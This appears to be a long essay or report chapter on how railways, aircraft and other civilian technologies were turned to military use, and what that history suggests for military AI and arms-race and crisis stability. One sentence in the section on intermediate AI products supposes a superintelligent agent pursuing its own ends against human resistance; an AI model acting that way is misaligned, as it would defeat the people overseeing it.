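# How civilian technologies were turned to military use, and what this implies for AI

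## General-purpose technologies, dual use and arms-race stability

Armed forces have often taken up technologies that civilians developed and paid for. Railways carried freight and passengers before they carried armies. Electricity powered factories while navies were still learning to use it for searchlights and gun control. Airlines and air forces used aircraft during the same period. Nuclear fission, by contrast, was used in weapons before it was used to generate power. Private companies now do most of the work on artificial intelligence (AI), largely for civilian customers, and armed forces are adapting the results. How useful is the military history of these earlier technologies as a guide to AI?

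What people expect AI to do to warfare depends a lot on which earlier technology they compare it to. Someone who thinks of AI as a new atomic bomb will look for a decisive weapon, a secret state project and a short list of countries that possess it, while someone who thinks of electricity will expect many modest changes, spread over every branch of an army and over decades. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, criticizes much writing on AI and war for treating AI as a narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, even though the slogan that AI is the new electricity is now common.

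### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argued that a few key technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth, naming the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as candidates. They identified three characteristics of such technologies.

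General-purpose technologies have three characteristics. The first is pervasiveness, meaning that many industries use the technology as an input. The same electricity supply runs a toaster, a hospital ward and a steelworks. The second is an inherent potential for improvement. A new laptop, for example, is noticeably better than a ten-year-old one. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Once houses had electric power, inventing the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner became worthwhile.

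The third characteristic explains why these technologies take so long to show their full effect. A steam-powered factory had one central drive shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* describes how electric motors on individual machines let owners arrange the machines in the order the work required. This helped make Ford's assembly line possible. But somebody had to design new machine tools and rethink the factory layout, and a factory that only replaced its steam engine with a large electric motor got little of the benefit.

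A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy, and reaches its full effect only when other technologies and organisations adapt to it.

Ding and Dafoe class AI as a general-purpose technology and think it plausible that its impact will match electricity's. One reason to class it this way is that developers, whose older models learned a single task such as recognising images, now build foundation models, which are language models that users can turn to many tasks. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) traces this shift to the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that made foundation models possible. The economic evidence is less settled, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, still describe generative AI's effect on labour productivity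 as uncertain.

That uncertainty does not by itself count against calling AI a general-purpose technology. Bekar and his co-authors argue that the definition should leave out a technology's effects on the whole economy, and they give the laser as an example. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many later inventions depend on them, yet lasers did not greatly disrupt the economy because they fitted easily into existing ways of working. AI could likewise meet the three criteria without producing the jump in productivity that some people expect.

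### Dual use is a wider category

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, since armies need light, transport and calculation too. But not every dual-use technology is general-purpose, and the historical examples usually cited in arguments about AI include some that are general-purpose and some that are only dual-use.

Electricity meets all three criteria. In Ding and Dafoe's view, aircraft meet only two. Aircraft keep improving and combine well with other technologies, but aircraft propulsion has a limited range of uses. Ding and Dafoe offer a rough linguistic test. People speak of the electrification or computerization of an army because the change affected every part of it, but there is no such word for aircraft engines.

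Nuclear power is also dual-use without being general-purpose. Its civilian and military branches have grown apart, and a state can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a broadly strong civilian nuclear industry. Ding and Dafoe point out that fission had few military applications, essentially nuclear weapons, but that these had wide strategic consequences that were hard to foresee. A technology therefore does not need to be general-purpose to transform world politics.

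Bekar and his co-authors offer two definitions of a general-purpose technology. The first requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy. The second, which they prefer, requires only that it be widely used across most of the economy. Technologies with a single broad function can therefore qualify, and the railway and the aeroplane both count. NCSES, the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, instead treats the American railway system as a complement to the steam engine. Bekar and his co-authors concede that the boundary is a matter of degree. In their view, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but no single year marks the change.

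The stricter definition is more useful for military questions, because a technology that can do many different jobs in an army raises different problems from one that does a single job very well. Railways are hard to classify because they did one job, moving people and goods, but the economy depended on them so heavily that armies could hardly plan without them.

### Militarization and weaponization

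Another way to sort the cases is by what armies did with the technology. Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, distinguishes militarization from weaponization. In militarization, armed forces use a technology that is widely used by civilians to improve things they already do. Railways, for example, moved soldiers and supplies faster but did not change the rifles the soldiers fought with. In weaponization, a state uses the technical principle to make a new kind of weapon, as the United States did with nuclear fission during the Second World War.

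Zeng attaches a set of expectations to each path:

| | Militarization (railways) | Weaponization (fission) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives development | Private firms and states, for civilian and military reasons | The state, in secret, for military reasons |
| Effect on war | Indirect: better logistics, mobility and command | Direct: destructive power that can end a war or deter one |
| How long an early lead lasts | Usually not long, because rivals can acquire the technology too | Long, because the weapon is complex and states guard it closely |

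According to Zeng, a technology's path depends on how much civilian use it has. AI has a great deal, so Zeng expects militarization and finds it in image recognition for drones, faster data processing for commanders and better supply forecasting.

The distinction is useful, but Zeng acknowledges that it rests on two cases and has no numerical threshold for "high" or "low" dual use. Two cases are weak evidence here, because railways and fission differ not only in civilian usefulness but also in century, secrecy and, above all, physics. Splitting atoms releases enormous energy, which alone might explain why fission produced a bomb and railways did not. Aircraft fit neither category well, since the same industry produced airliners and bombers.

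AI is also hard to fit into the framework. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), AI is already part of deployed weapon systems, including uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. AI may only improve existing platforms, as Zeng would argue, but at some point a drone that finds its own targets is a different weapon from one that a pilot steers, and the framework has no test for when that point arrives.

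Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Zeng expects militarized technologies to spread quickly and early leads to fade, though he makes a partial exception for AI because it needs advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Ding and Dafoe doubt that general-purpose technologies reduce differences in military power at all. They conclude from their study of electricity that the advantage goes to armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If they are right, buying a few AI systems will do little for a country that lacks the engineers to adapt them.

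Both arguments concern the broader category of military repurposing, which means taking technology or production capacity that civilian demand built up or sustains and putting it to military use. The definition includes production capacity because a state can repurpose factories, engineers and data centres as well as finished products.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of stability

When one state turns a civilian technology to military use, its neighbours often cannot tell whether the purpose is defence or attack, and sometimes the state itself has not decided. Political scientists call the resulting problem the security dilemma. The measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond, which may leave both worse off.

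Before the First World War, a railway line to the border could carry troops there equally fast for defence or attack, so France and Germany could each honestly describe their own lines as a precaution. By Zeng's figures, France went from four front-line railway lines in 1870 to sixteen in 1913, and Germany from nine to thirteen.

How badly such a rivalry ends depends on two conditions that are easy to confuse. Arms-race stability means that rivals' armaments settle at some level over years of budgets and construction, because neither gains by building more. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking or mobilizing first in a confrontation, which may last only days or hours.

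Arms-race stability does not guarantee crisis stability. In a hypothetical case, two states each have 100 missiles in silos whose locations both know. Each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. Each side can count the other's silos by satellite and knows that the other would immediately match any addition, so neither gains by building more and the arms race is stable. In a crisis, however, the side that fires first can use 67 missiles, carrying 201 warheads, to destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles and still have 33 in reserve. Each government therefore has a reason to fire first, even if both want peace.

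If two states keep their missiles on submarines that neither navy can find, neither can disarm the other by firing first, so a crisis between them is stable. Their arms race may still be unstable. One state builds interceptors to shoot down some of the incoming missiles, the other adds missiles to get past them, and the first orders more interceptors. This can go on for decades without either side coming close to blocking a retaliation.

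AI could upset either kind of stability without affecting the other. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that military AI could make crises more dangerous by eroding states' confidence in a second strike, meaning their ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. It also warns of cyber threats to command systems and more false alarms in early warning. In the invented case, software that could find the submarines would restore the advantage of shooting first, even though nobody had built more missiles. A false belief that a rival had such software might also be enough to destabilize a crisis.

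Zeng argues that satellites can monitor missile silos but not a rival's progress in AI, so each side assumes the worst and keeps investing. Zeng reasons more from the nature of the technology than from observed behaviour, and calls the AI part of the analysis partly conjectural. The argument still helps explain why civilian use matters to arms control. Limits on a military technology are easier to agree on when outsiders can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, and when it is not too deeply integrated into the rest of the economy.

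### Intermediate AI products and superintelligent agents

None of these dangers requires a machine with plans of its own. Discussion of catastrophic risk from AI often centres on a superintelligent agent, a single AI system that pursues its own goals and far surpasses humans in nearly every field. Railways and electricity had no goals, so their history is of little use for understanding such an agent, but it is more useful for understanding the AI that armed forces are buying.

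Debates about advanced AI often lack clarity over key concepts, according to LawAI's literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. Here, "intermediate AI product" means an AI system that falls short of superintelligence and does a bounded job inside a human organisation. Such a system might sort drone images for an analyst, rank possible targets for a commander or draft options for a minister. Many of these products are decision-support systems, software that gathers data and proposes assessments or actions to a human who decides.

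The word "intermediate" refers to a system's role as well as its ability. A very capable language model is still an intermediate product when it summarises intelligence reports for an officer to read. Systems that receive a broad assignment and choose their own steps over a long period are harder to classify. They have more freedom than a program that labels photographs, but they still work towards a goal that someone else has set.

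The two kinds of system would also cause harm in different ways. The fear with a superintelligent agent is that it would pursue its own ends against human resistance. An intermediate product can do what its makers intended and still contribute to a war, either by misreading a radar signal or by reading it correctly but so fast that nobody has time to check. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, treat the meeting of AI and nuclear weapons as a danger that exists today and work through six hypothetical scenarios. In cases like these, the people and institutions around the software matter as much as the software itself: who reads its output, how much they trust it, and what the other side believes it can do.

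## Railways and the mobilization timetable

Private companies in Britain built the first steam railways to carry coal, cotton and paying passengers, and soldiers soon tried them too. When the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, a British regiment covered its 34 miles in two hours instead of two days on foot, according to Pratt's *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest* (1915). By 1914 every large army in Europe had a plan for mobilization, which meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier with horses and guns. Much of each plan was a railway timetable, and some historians have blamed the outbreak of the First World War on those timetables.

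### From commercial lines to war plans

Civilians made the military case for railways before most soldiers did. Zeng credits the German economist Friedrich List, whose proposals in the 1830s linked railways to the movement of large armies. Pratt names Friedrich Harkort, a Westphalian industrialist who argued in 1833 that a line along the right bank of the Rhine would let Prussia bring up defenders before the French could cross. Harkort wanted a railway from Minden to Cologne, and defence was one more reason to build it. Prussian officials dismissed his ideas as "nonsensical fancies", and a Berlin pamphlet of 1836 included a calculation, based on the locomotives of the day, that troops would arrive sooner if they marched.

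In 1842 the Saxon writer Carl Eduard Pönitz published a scheme for a railway network across all of Germany, which would help industry and let the country defend itself against France and Russia. That same year a French deputy warned the Chamber about the German lines converging on the Rhine, which he said the Germans themselves called "aggressive lines". Writers in both countries already feared a sudden invasion by rail, although no army had yet moved a large force by train.

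The first attempts gave the sceptics some support. Prussia sent a corps of more than 12,000 men to Cracow by rail in 1846. In 1850 Austria moved 75,000 men about 150 miles by rail to the Silesian frontier. With a single track, too few staff and wagons, and no regulations for troop transport, the journey took 26 days, as long as it would have taken on foot. A year later 14,500 men, with nearly 2,000 horses and 48 guns, travelled 187 miles by rail from Cracow to Hradish in two days, a journey that would have taken about fifteen days on foot. (Zeng dates this movement to 1846, reverses its direction and attributes it to Prussia.) Locomotives had hardly changed between 1850 and 1851, so the improvement came mainly from better preparation.

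In the Italian war of 1859, French railways carried 604,000 men in 86 days, and on the main route to the south they moved troops about six times as fast as marching. But the army's administration could not keep up, a weakness that would last for decades. The day after they defeated the Austrians in June, the French had nothing to eat except mouldy biscuit and could not pursue them.

Armies therefore needed some control over railways they did not own. In January 1862, during the American Civil War, Congress authorized the president to seize any railway that public safety required. The federal government took over 2,105 miles of line, put an experienced railway manager in charge, and returned the lines to their owners in 1865. Prussia drew on the American example and set up a railway section in its General Staff in 1864. Two years later, a commission made up of a staff officer and a Ministry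 of Commerce official ran its deployment, with further commissions for the individual lines.

States also influenced how companies built the lines. *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell, 1992), a comparison of French and German railways, describes how French state engineers imposed strict specifications on private companies, which made new lines more expensive. German builders had no uniform rules and tended to lay single track. This saved money in peacetime, but an army can move far more on a double line, because troop trains on a single track have to wait for the empty trains coming back.

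After 1866 the Prussians wrote detailed rules for moving troops by rail. A secret regulation of 1867 gave each army corps its own railway line and provided for halts every 100 to 125 miles to feed the men and water the horses. The line commissions fixed the running times and decided where the troops would stop for coffee.

### The wars of 1866 and 1870

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, treated a war with Austria largely as a railway problem. He calculated in his April 1866 *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* that Prussia could use five lines to concentrate its army on the Saxon and Bohemian border in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men.

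Moltke worried less about Bavaria's army of about 40,000 than about its railway. With only its own line, Austria could bring up no more than 100,000 men from its distant provinces by the 31st day. If Bavaria opened the line through Regensburg, Austria could bring up about 182,000. Moltke concluded that success depended on Prussia deciding for war before Austria did, "if possible, right now". A general who can count on a twenty-day head start has a strong reason to want his government to move first, and this makes crises unstable.

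Specialist histories put Prussia's deployment at about three weeks, which is close to the 25 days Moltke planned. Zeng writes that Prussia moved 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to Königgrätz, the site of the decisive battle, within two days, but a rough calculation rules this out. By Pratt's figures for 1870, the Germans used about 1,200 trains for 350,000 men, or one train for every 290 men with their share of horses and guns. At that rate, 197,000 men would fill about 675 trains. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* cites the military historian Martin van Creveld's estimate that a line could carry eight to twelve trains a day in 1870. Five lines would then need eleven to seventeen days of steady running. Finishing in two days would have required almost 70 trains a day on every line, more than van Creveld's figure for even the busiest lines of 1914. The trains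 also took the army only as far as the frontier, and it marched from there to Königgrätz.

The mistake matters because a two-day deployment would have left Austria no time to respond and diplomats no time to talk. The actual deployment left time for both. King Wilhelm ignored Moltke's advice to mobilize at once and waited until May. His troops entered Saxony only in mid-June, after the army had been mobilized for weeks.

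In 1870 the Germans had nine lines to the French frontier, six Prussian and three in the southern states, while France had four. Pratt writes that the German railways carried 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and vehicles between 24 July and 3 August. An account on the history site Weapons and Warfare gives nearly 400,000 men in eighteen days, rather than the planned twenty. The two accounts are consistent if the eighteen days run from the mobilization order in mid-July and Pratt counts only the days on which the trains ran. Even in this celebrated deployment, a train on one route took 90 hours instead of 40.

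Van Creveld, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, thought that the French railways of 1870 were better than the German ones on practically every count, but France lacked an organisation that could use them. Mitchell describes slow mobilization, confusion between civil and military authorities, and disorder at the stations near the frontier. The difference between nine lines and four therefore does not fully explain the outcome. The army with the better civilian technology did not automatically get the better military result, which is consistent with Ding and Dafoe's argument about electricity.

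### Beyond the railhead

Trains were much better at bringing an army to the frontier than at feeding it afterwards. Van Creveld made this argument in *When demigods rode rails* (2023), the chapter on the railway wars in his history of military supply. Beyond the railhead, the last station that trains could reach, everything had to go by horse-drawn wagon, and an advancing army moved further from the railhead every day.

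The German campaign of 1870 went wrong in this way. Once the troops had left, officers and contractors sent food after them as fast as they could load it, to stations with too few sidings and too few men to unload. Some officers used the wagons as warehouses instead of emptying them. By 5 September, five lines held 2,322 loaded wagons with 16,830 tons of provisions, enough to feed the Second Army for 26 days, while soldiers at the front went hungry. The First Army began the war with 2,000 road vehicles and had twenty available in mid-October. Pratt was writing in wartime Britain and wanted to discredit the legend of German efficiency, but van Creveld reached a similar conclusion without that motive. According to HistoryNet, French fortresses also blocked the captured lines, and the troops lived off the countryside, as they had in Bohemia.

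Living off the country became harder as armies grew and their guns fired more. *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, a post on the blog Book and Sword, summarizes van Creveld's view that the armies of 1914 depended on railways in a way that those of 1870 had not. The Germans could still take most of their food from French farms, but they could not get artillery shells there. An attacker in 1914 could therefore reach the border faster than ever but would struggle more to supply itself with every mile beyond it, while the defender fell back towards its own stations.

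### The railway race before 1914

France drew the lesson that it needed more lines and a better way to run them. By Zeng's counts, which come from Stevenson's *War by timetable?* (1999), France had quadrupled its front-line railways by 1913, while Germany had added nearly half as many again. Those counts understate the growth in capacity because, by Van Creveld's estimate, the number of trains a single line could carry had also risen fivefold, to between 40 and 60 a day by 1914. Together, the two sets of figures imply that Germany could send roughly seven times as many trains to the frontier as in 1870, and France twenty times as many.

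France and Prussia paid for their railways differently. In France, private companies kept their concessions after an attempt at nationalization failed, and the state subsidized what the companies would not build alone. The Freycinet Plan of the late 1870s, named after the minister of public works, planned nearly 8,000 kilometres of railway, which Mitchell describes as a covert network of military connections. It was also a public works programme, and it stopped abruptly after the French stock market crashed in 1882. The Prussian state bought and ran almost every line north of the river Main. In Russia, French investors and loans helped pay for the lines towards the German border. According to *Origins of WWI* (2015), a textbook chapter, the motive was that the French government wanted Russia to put immediate pressure on Germany if war came.

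Britain had no land frontier with a rival, but its railway companies made plans too. *A fruitful collaboration*, a study of the army and the railways between 1910 and 1914, confirms one writer's guess at the time that company managers held a secret timetable for mobilization.

Most of Europe's railway track in 1914 carried freight and passengers and would have existed without any general staff, so its total length is a poor measure of an arms race. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, cites growth from 105,000 kilometres of track in 1870 to 290,000 in 1914 and calls it an arms race as lethal in intent as the nuclear one. The number of lines to a frontier is a better measure, although those lines also carried coal and grain. An outsider could count the tracks and platforms near a border and see when a country station had far more of them than its village needed, but intentions were harder to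 infer.

Military demands sometimes hindered trade. Merchants on both sides of the Vosges mountains wanted a railway through them, and a Franco-German committee with offices in Paris and Berlin promoted it. French planners rejected all nine proposed routes because any of them might give a German army quick access to the fortress of Épinal. They proposed a tenth route that stayed on French soil, and the dispute ended in deadlock.

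Elsewhere, trade continued despite the rivalry. From about 1900 France bought a third of its locomotives from Germany, even though it was planning its railways for a possible war with that country. German factories built around 1,500 locomotives a year, and French factories about 500 or fewer. One member of the French technical committee suspected a German plot to ruin French industry. The railway companies replied that they needed engines and that their first duty was to their investors.

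By 1914 France had largely closed the railway gap with Germany that existed in 1870, and Russia was catching up. This was dangerous for Germany because the Schlieffen Plan, named after an earlier chief of the General Staff, sent most of the army west to defeat France first and relied on Russia mobilizing slowly. Every new Russian line reduced the time Germany had to defeat France. German generals said openly that they could win a war now but might not in two or three years, so a slow competition in railway building had become a reason to fight early.

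### Did timetables cause the First World War?

In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known version of the argument, writing that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. As The National Archives summarizes him, each army's plan depended so heavily on trains that stopping it partway would unravel the whole process, and the lost opportunity might never return. On this view, a government that mobilized as a threat could not then withdraw the threat. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) had given a similar account, in which rulers try to avoid war but military schedules force them into it. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

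An exchange in Berlin on 1 August 1914 seems to prove Taylor right. Wilhelm II had just signed the order that made 2 August the first day of German mobilization when a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff and nephew of the Moltke of 1866, that they could now send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke refused. By his own later account, he said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, that the plan had taken a year of work, and that changing it would leave a disorderly crowd on the Russian border without supplies. The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different reply.

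The Kaiser accepted this about the trains, but not that he had to attack France. He ordered a halt at the border of Luxembourg. In a telegram to King George V, which Weapons and Warfare reproduces, he said that he could not countermand mobilization for "technical reasons", but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality, and would use his troops elsewhere. Late that evening a reply from London showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British position. Britain had never made the offer that might have tested the timetable, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

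General Hermann von Staabs (often spelled Staab in English), who had headed the General Staff's railway department, was furious when he learned after the war what Moltke had said. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on two fronts"), Staabs (1925) used charts and tables to argue that the railways could have turned the army around. According to the military historian Tsouras (2013), Staabs claimed that they could have moved four armies and a million men east in ten days.

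Staabs was defending his department's honour eleven years later, with a paper plan that never had to cope with breakdowns. But Moltke also had an interest in calling the change impossible, since it would have wrecked the only plan he had ready. Their claims conflict less than they seem to. Staabs needed ten days, and he did not have to worry about what the French might do while a million men were crossing Germany by train. Moltke faced a demand to change everything that evening. The railways could probably have carried the army east, but the ten days this took would have been dangerous.

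Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of international politics, doubts that leaders lost control to mobilization timetables in 1914. He makes his case in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2017), a forum on the causes of the war. On 24 and 25 July, Russian ministers approved measures that would let their army mobilize faster later. Trachtenberg argues that they knew Germany might respond and that events would then move quickly, because they tried to keep the measures secret, which would have been pointless if the measures carried no risk. Secrecy would also have gained Russia time against Germany, so it does not show exactly how much danger the ministers saw. But surprise was worth having only against an opponent who was likely to react, and Trachtenberg shows that on 30 July the French advised the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

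He also argues that governments moved towards war partly because the danger gave their demands weight. If mobilization had been safe, it would have put no pressure on anyone to compromise. Yet he finds it astonishing how little thought governments gave to the terms of a settlement. On this view, the war resulted from a risk that they understood when they took it.

The other contributors to the forum attack Trachtenberg, but they do not revive the timetable explanation. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, which would make the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction. Stephen Schuker also puts the main responsibility on Germany's leaders. Trachtenberg, Copeland and Schuker all explain the war by the choices people made, though they disagree sharply about who chose what.

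Some of Taylor's argument still holds. On 28 July the younger Moltke warned his government that the military situation was becoming less favourable from day to day. In the version that reached the chancellor a day later, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed for mobilization and accepted that France would probably join the war. Generals on each side watched the other's preparations and saw their own advantage shrinking. Railways increased this pressure by making each day matter militarily. Ministers still had about a week to talk, far longer than they might have if decisions were made at machine speed.

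### What the railways forced and what planners chose

An army that wanted to use railways had to plan ahead, because two trains cannot use the same stretch of track at once and a corps that arrives before its horses and guns is of little use. Austria in 1850 and France in 1870 improvised, with poor results. Changing a plan halfway would have delayed any army by days, however clever its staff. Once one country could concentrate its troops in three weeks, a neighbour that needed six had to build more lines or risk being attacked before it was ready.

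Railway technology did not require Germany to have only one plan. Its General Staff had maintained an alternative plan to send the main army east, but stopped updating it in 1913. When Moltke told the Kaiser that an eastern deployment was impossible, he was partly describing the result of that decision.

The link between mobilizing and attacking was also mostly a German choice. The German plan required the army to seize the Belgian railway junction of Liège within days so that the trains could keep running west, and German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, the third day of mobilization. Prussia, by contrast, had mobilized in 1866 and then waited. France also mobilized by railway timetable in 1914, but it held its troops ten kilometres back from the German border to show that it did not intend to attack.

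If anything, railways favoured defenders, who could send reserves to a threatened point on their own undamaged lines while the attackers walked and waited for engineers to repair the track behind them. Van Evera (1984), a political scientist, lists railways with the machine gun and barbed wire among the inventions that helped defenders before 1914. Europeans nevertheless came to believe that attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short. The wars of 1866 and 1870 had encouraged that belief, and the supply trains stuck behind the German army had made much less impression.

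## Aircraft and the attempt to separate civil from military flying

Armies adopted aeroplanes before a civil industry existed, whereas railways had carried civilians for decades before armies depended on them. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and the US Army bought one of their machines in 1909, when no airline anywhere operated aeroplanes. The first bombing from an aeroplane took place on 1 November 1911, during Italy's war against the Ottoman Empire in Libya, when the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped four grenades by hand on enemy camps near Tripoli.

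### The Hague declarations

Governments had tried to forbid such attacks before aeroplanes existed. Armies had already used balloons on a small scale, and Russia proposed a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from them in its programme for the first Hague Peace Conference, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907). The resulting declaration of 1899, in the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ran for only five years and applied only to wars between states that had accepted it. It ceased to apply in a war once a state that had not accepted it joined either side. France ratified the declaration in 1900, and the ban expired in September 1905, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records.

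A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, this time until the close of a third conference, which never met. The UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) lists Britain and the United States but not France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. In 1899 a balloon went where the wind took it, so a state gave up little by promising not to bomb from one. By 1907 France and Germany had airships that could be steered, which is probably why they no longer wanted to make the promise.

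The renewed declaration also kept the clause that released all parties once a country outside the declaration joined a war (UK Foreign Office, 1910). The Ottoman Empire had signed but Italy had not, so Gavotti's grenades did not violate it. Germany, France and Russia were also outside the declaration, so it restrained nobody when they went to war in August 1914.

Britain, France and Germany went to war in August 1914 with a few hundred aeroplanes between them. Each built roughly 50,000 more before the end of 1918. When the orders stopped, Europe had factories with no customers, surplus bombers and thousands of trained pilots, and the first airlines used all three. In France, the Farman company designed its Goliath as a bomber in 1918, sold it as an airliner in 1919, and later built bomber versions for the French army and navy. Unlike the railways, which were a civilian industry before armies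 used them, civil aviation grew out of a military industry, and governments then worried that it could be turned back to military use.

### What an airliner and a bomber shared

That worry grew because many people expected bombing to decide the next war. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces the British theory of the "knock-out blow", in which a surprise attack on cities would destroy civilian morale and force a surrender within days or weeks. Its best-known promoter was Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, a former British air representative at the League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War. Groves warned in 1922 that even if states disbanded their air forces, they could still bomb each other with airliners. He also wanted Britain to subsidise its airlines so that they would provide a bomber fleet in wartime.

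Civil and military aircraft had a lot in common around 1930, because both had to carry heavy loads over long distances and navigate in bad weather.

| | Airliner | Bomber | What conversion required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Passengers, luggage and mail | Bombs | Removing seats, fitting bomb racks and a release mechanism |
| Range | Several hundred kilometres between stops | Several hundred kilometres out and back | Often extra fuel tanks, which reduced the load |
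| Engines | Large and reliable | Often the same models | Little or nothing |
| Crew | Pilots used to long routes and night flying | The same, plus bomb aimers and gunners | Training the aimers and gunners, fitting guns and sights |
| Factory | Skilled workers making aircraft in small numbers | The same | New orders |

The German Junkers Ju 52/3m, a three-engined airliner that first flew in 1932, seated 17 passengers, who with their luggage weighed about a tonne and a half. The bomber version carried about the same weight in bombs. Junkers added to it a gun position on top and another that the crew could lower beneath the fuselage. BMW supplied the engines, which it had developed from an American design that it built under licence.

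Commercial incentives could lead airlines to acquire the features that a bomber needed, without secret military instructions. The United States told the Geneva Disarmament Conference, in the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932), that its government did not ask whether civil aeroplanes had features of military value. According to the same reply, the government paid companies that carried mail bonuses for flying at night or in fog, fitting radios, using multi-engine aircraft and carrying more passengers. Each bonus made commercial sense, and together they rewarded airlines for flying aircraft that would convert well to military use.

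But most civil aircraft were too small to matter. Of the 7,305 licensed American aeroplanes classified by type in the reply, fewer than 1,000 had a closed cabin and room for five or more people. A size limit would not have affected most private flying.

People at the time disagreed about how dangerous a converted airliner would be. The *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (League of Nations, 1932), submitted to the conference, claimed that mounting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Holman reports that Philip Noel Baker, a British professor of international relations and campaigner for disarmament, thought such conversions would be greatly inferior to aircraft built for fighting. These views are compatible. A makeshift bomber is easy to build but also easy to shoot down, so it poses little threat to a country with modern fighters. But airliners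 would become more dangerous as disarmament succeeded, because once every country had given up its air force, the country with the largest airline could assemble the strongest one.

German crews used the Ju 52 to bomb Republican forces in the Spanish Civil War from 1936, but it was slow, and faster bombers replaced it once modern Soviet fighters arrived. By then, designers were already making bombers and airliners increasingly different. A bomber carries its bombs near its centre of gravity so that it stays balanced when they fall, which puts the bomb bay where an airliner needs its cabin. When Heinkel offered its He 111 bomber as a ten-seat airliner, four of the passengers had to sit in the space meant for bombs.

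The Second World War widened the gap between bombers and airliners. Bombers gained armour, powered gun turrets and self-sealing fuel tanks, while airliners moved towards wide, pressurized cabins. The Germans armed the Focke-Wulf Condor, an airliner, to attack ships, but its fuselage sometimes broke on landing because the structure could not bear the extra load. Even so, manufacturers continued to use the same parts in civil and military aircraft. Boeing gave its Stratoliner the wings and engines of the B-17 bomber and a new, pressurized fuselage. Airliners also remained very useful to armies as transports, a role that needed hardly any conversion.

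### The limits on German aviation

The victors of 1918 made the first serious attempt to separate civil from military flying. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force, and the Allies stopped its factories from building any aircraft until May 1922. They then let German firms build civil aircraft within fixed limits. *German Aircraft*, a newspaper report of March 1922, describes the principle: any aircraft above a certain weight, size, speed or engine power would count as military, and its owners would have to destroy it.

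Under the rules of 1922, a German aeroplane could not fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000 metres, climb above 4,000 metres or carry a useful load of more than 600 kilograms. That load included the crew and instruments, which left room for at most four or five passengers. The rules also limited fuel, and therefore range. An Allied body, the Aeronautic Committee of Guarantee, supervised compliance, according to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*.

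These limits were useful because an inspector could measure them, but civil aviation improved every year while the limits stayed the same. Germany asked for a revision in March 1924, arguing that progress since 1922 had made the rules out of date, and the Allied experts unanimously recommended changes. The Allies raised the speed limit to 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit to 900 kilograms in June 1925, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. German manufacturers complained that there was no sharp line between civil and military aircraft and that the rules prevented them from making flying safer. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a limit that rules out powerful engines also rules out the reserve power that keeps an airliner flying when one engine stops.

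German companies also moved work abroad. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Junkers used a subsidiary in Sweden to turn its G 24 airliner into a bomber that the Soviet Union bought. The limits restricted what Germans could build in Germany but did much less to stop German engineers from learning to build larger aircraft.

Germany also had bargaining power, because airlines crossing central Europe wanted to fly over it and the Allies' treaty right to do so had ended at the start of 1923. When a British minister announced the relaxation of 1925, the first question from an MP was whether it would open German airspace to foreign aircraft. *An Air-Service Question* (Poverty Bay Herald, 1926) reported that by April 1926 negotiators had agreed on the air routes but were still arguing over Germany's demand that airlines be free to employ former air force officers. The Paris agreement of May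 1926 removed the technical limits on German civil aircraft, though military aircraft remained illegal.

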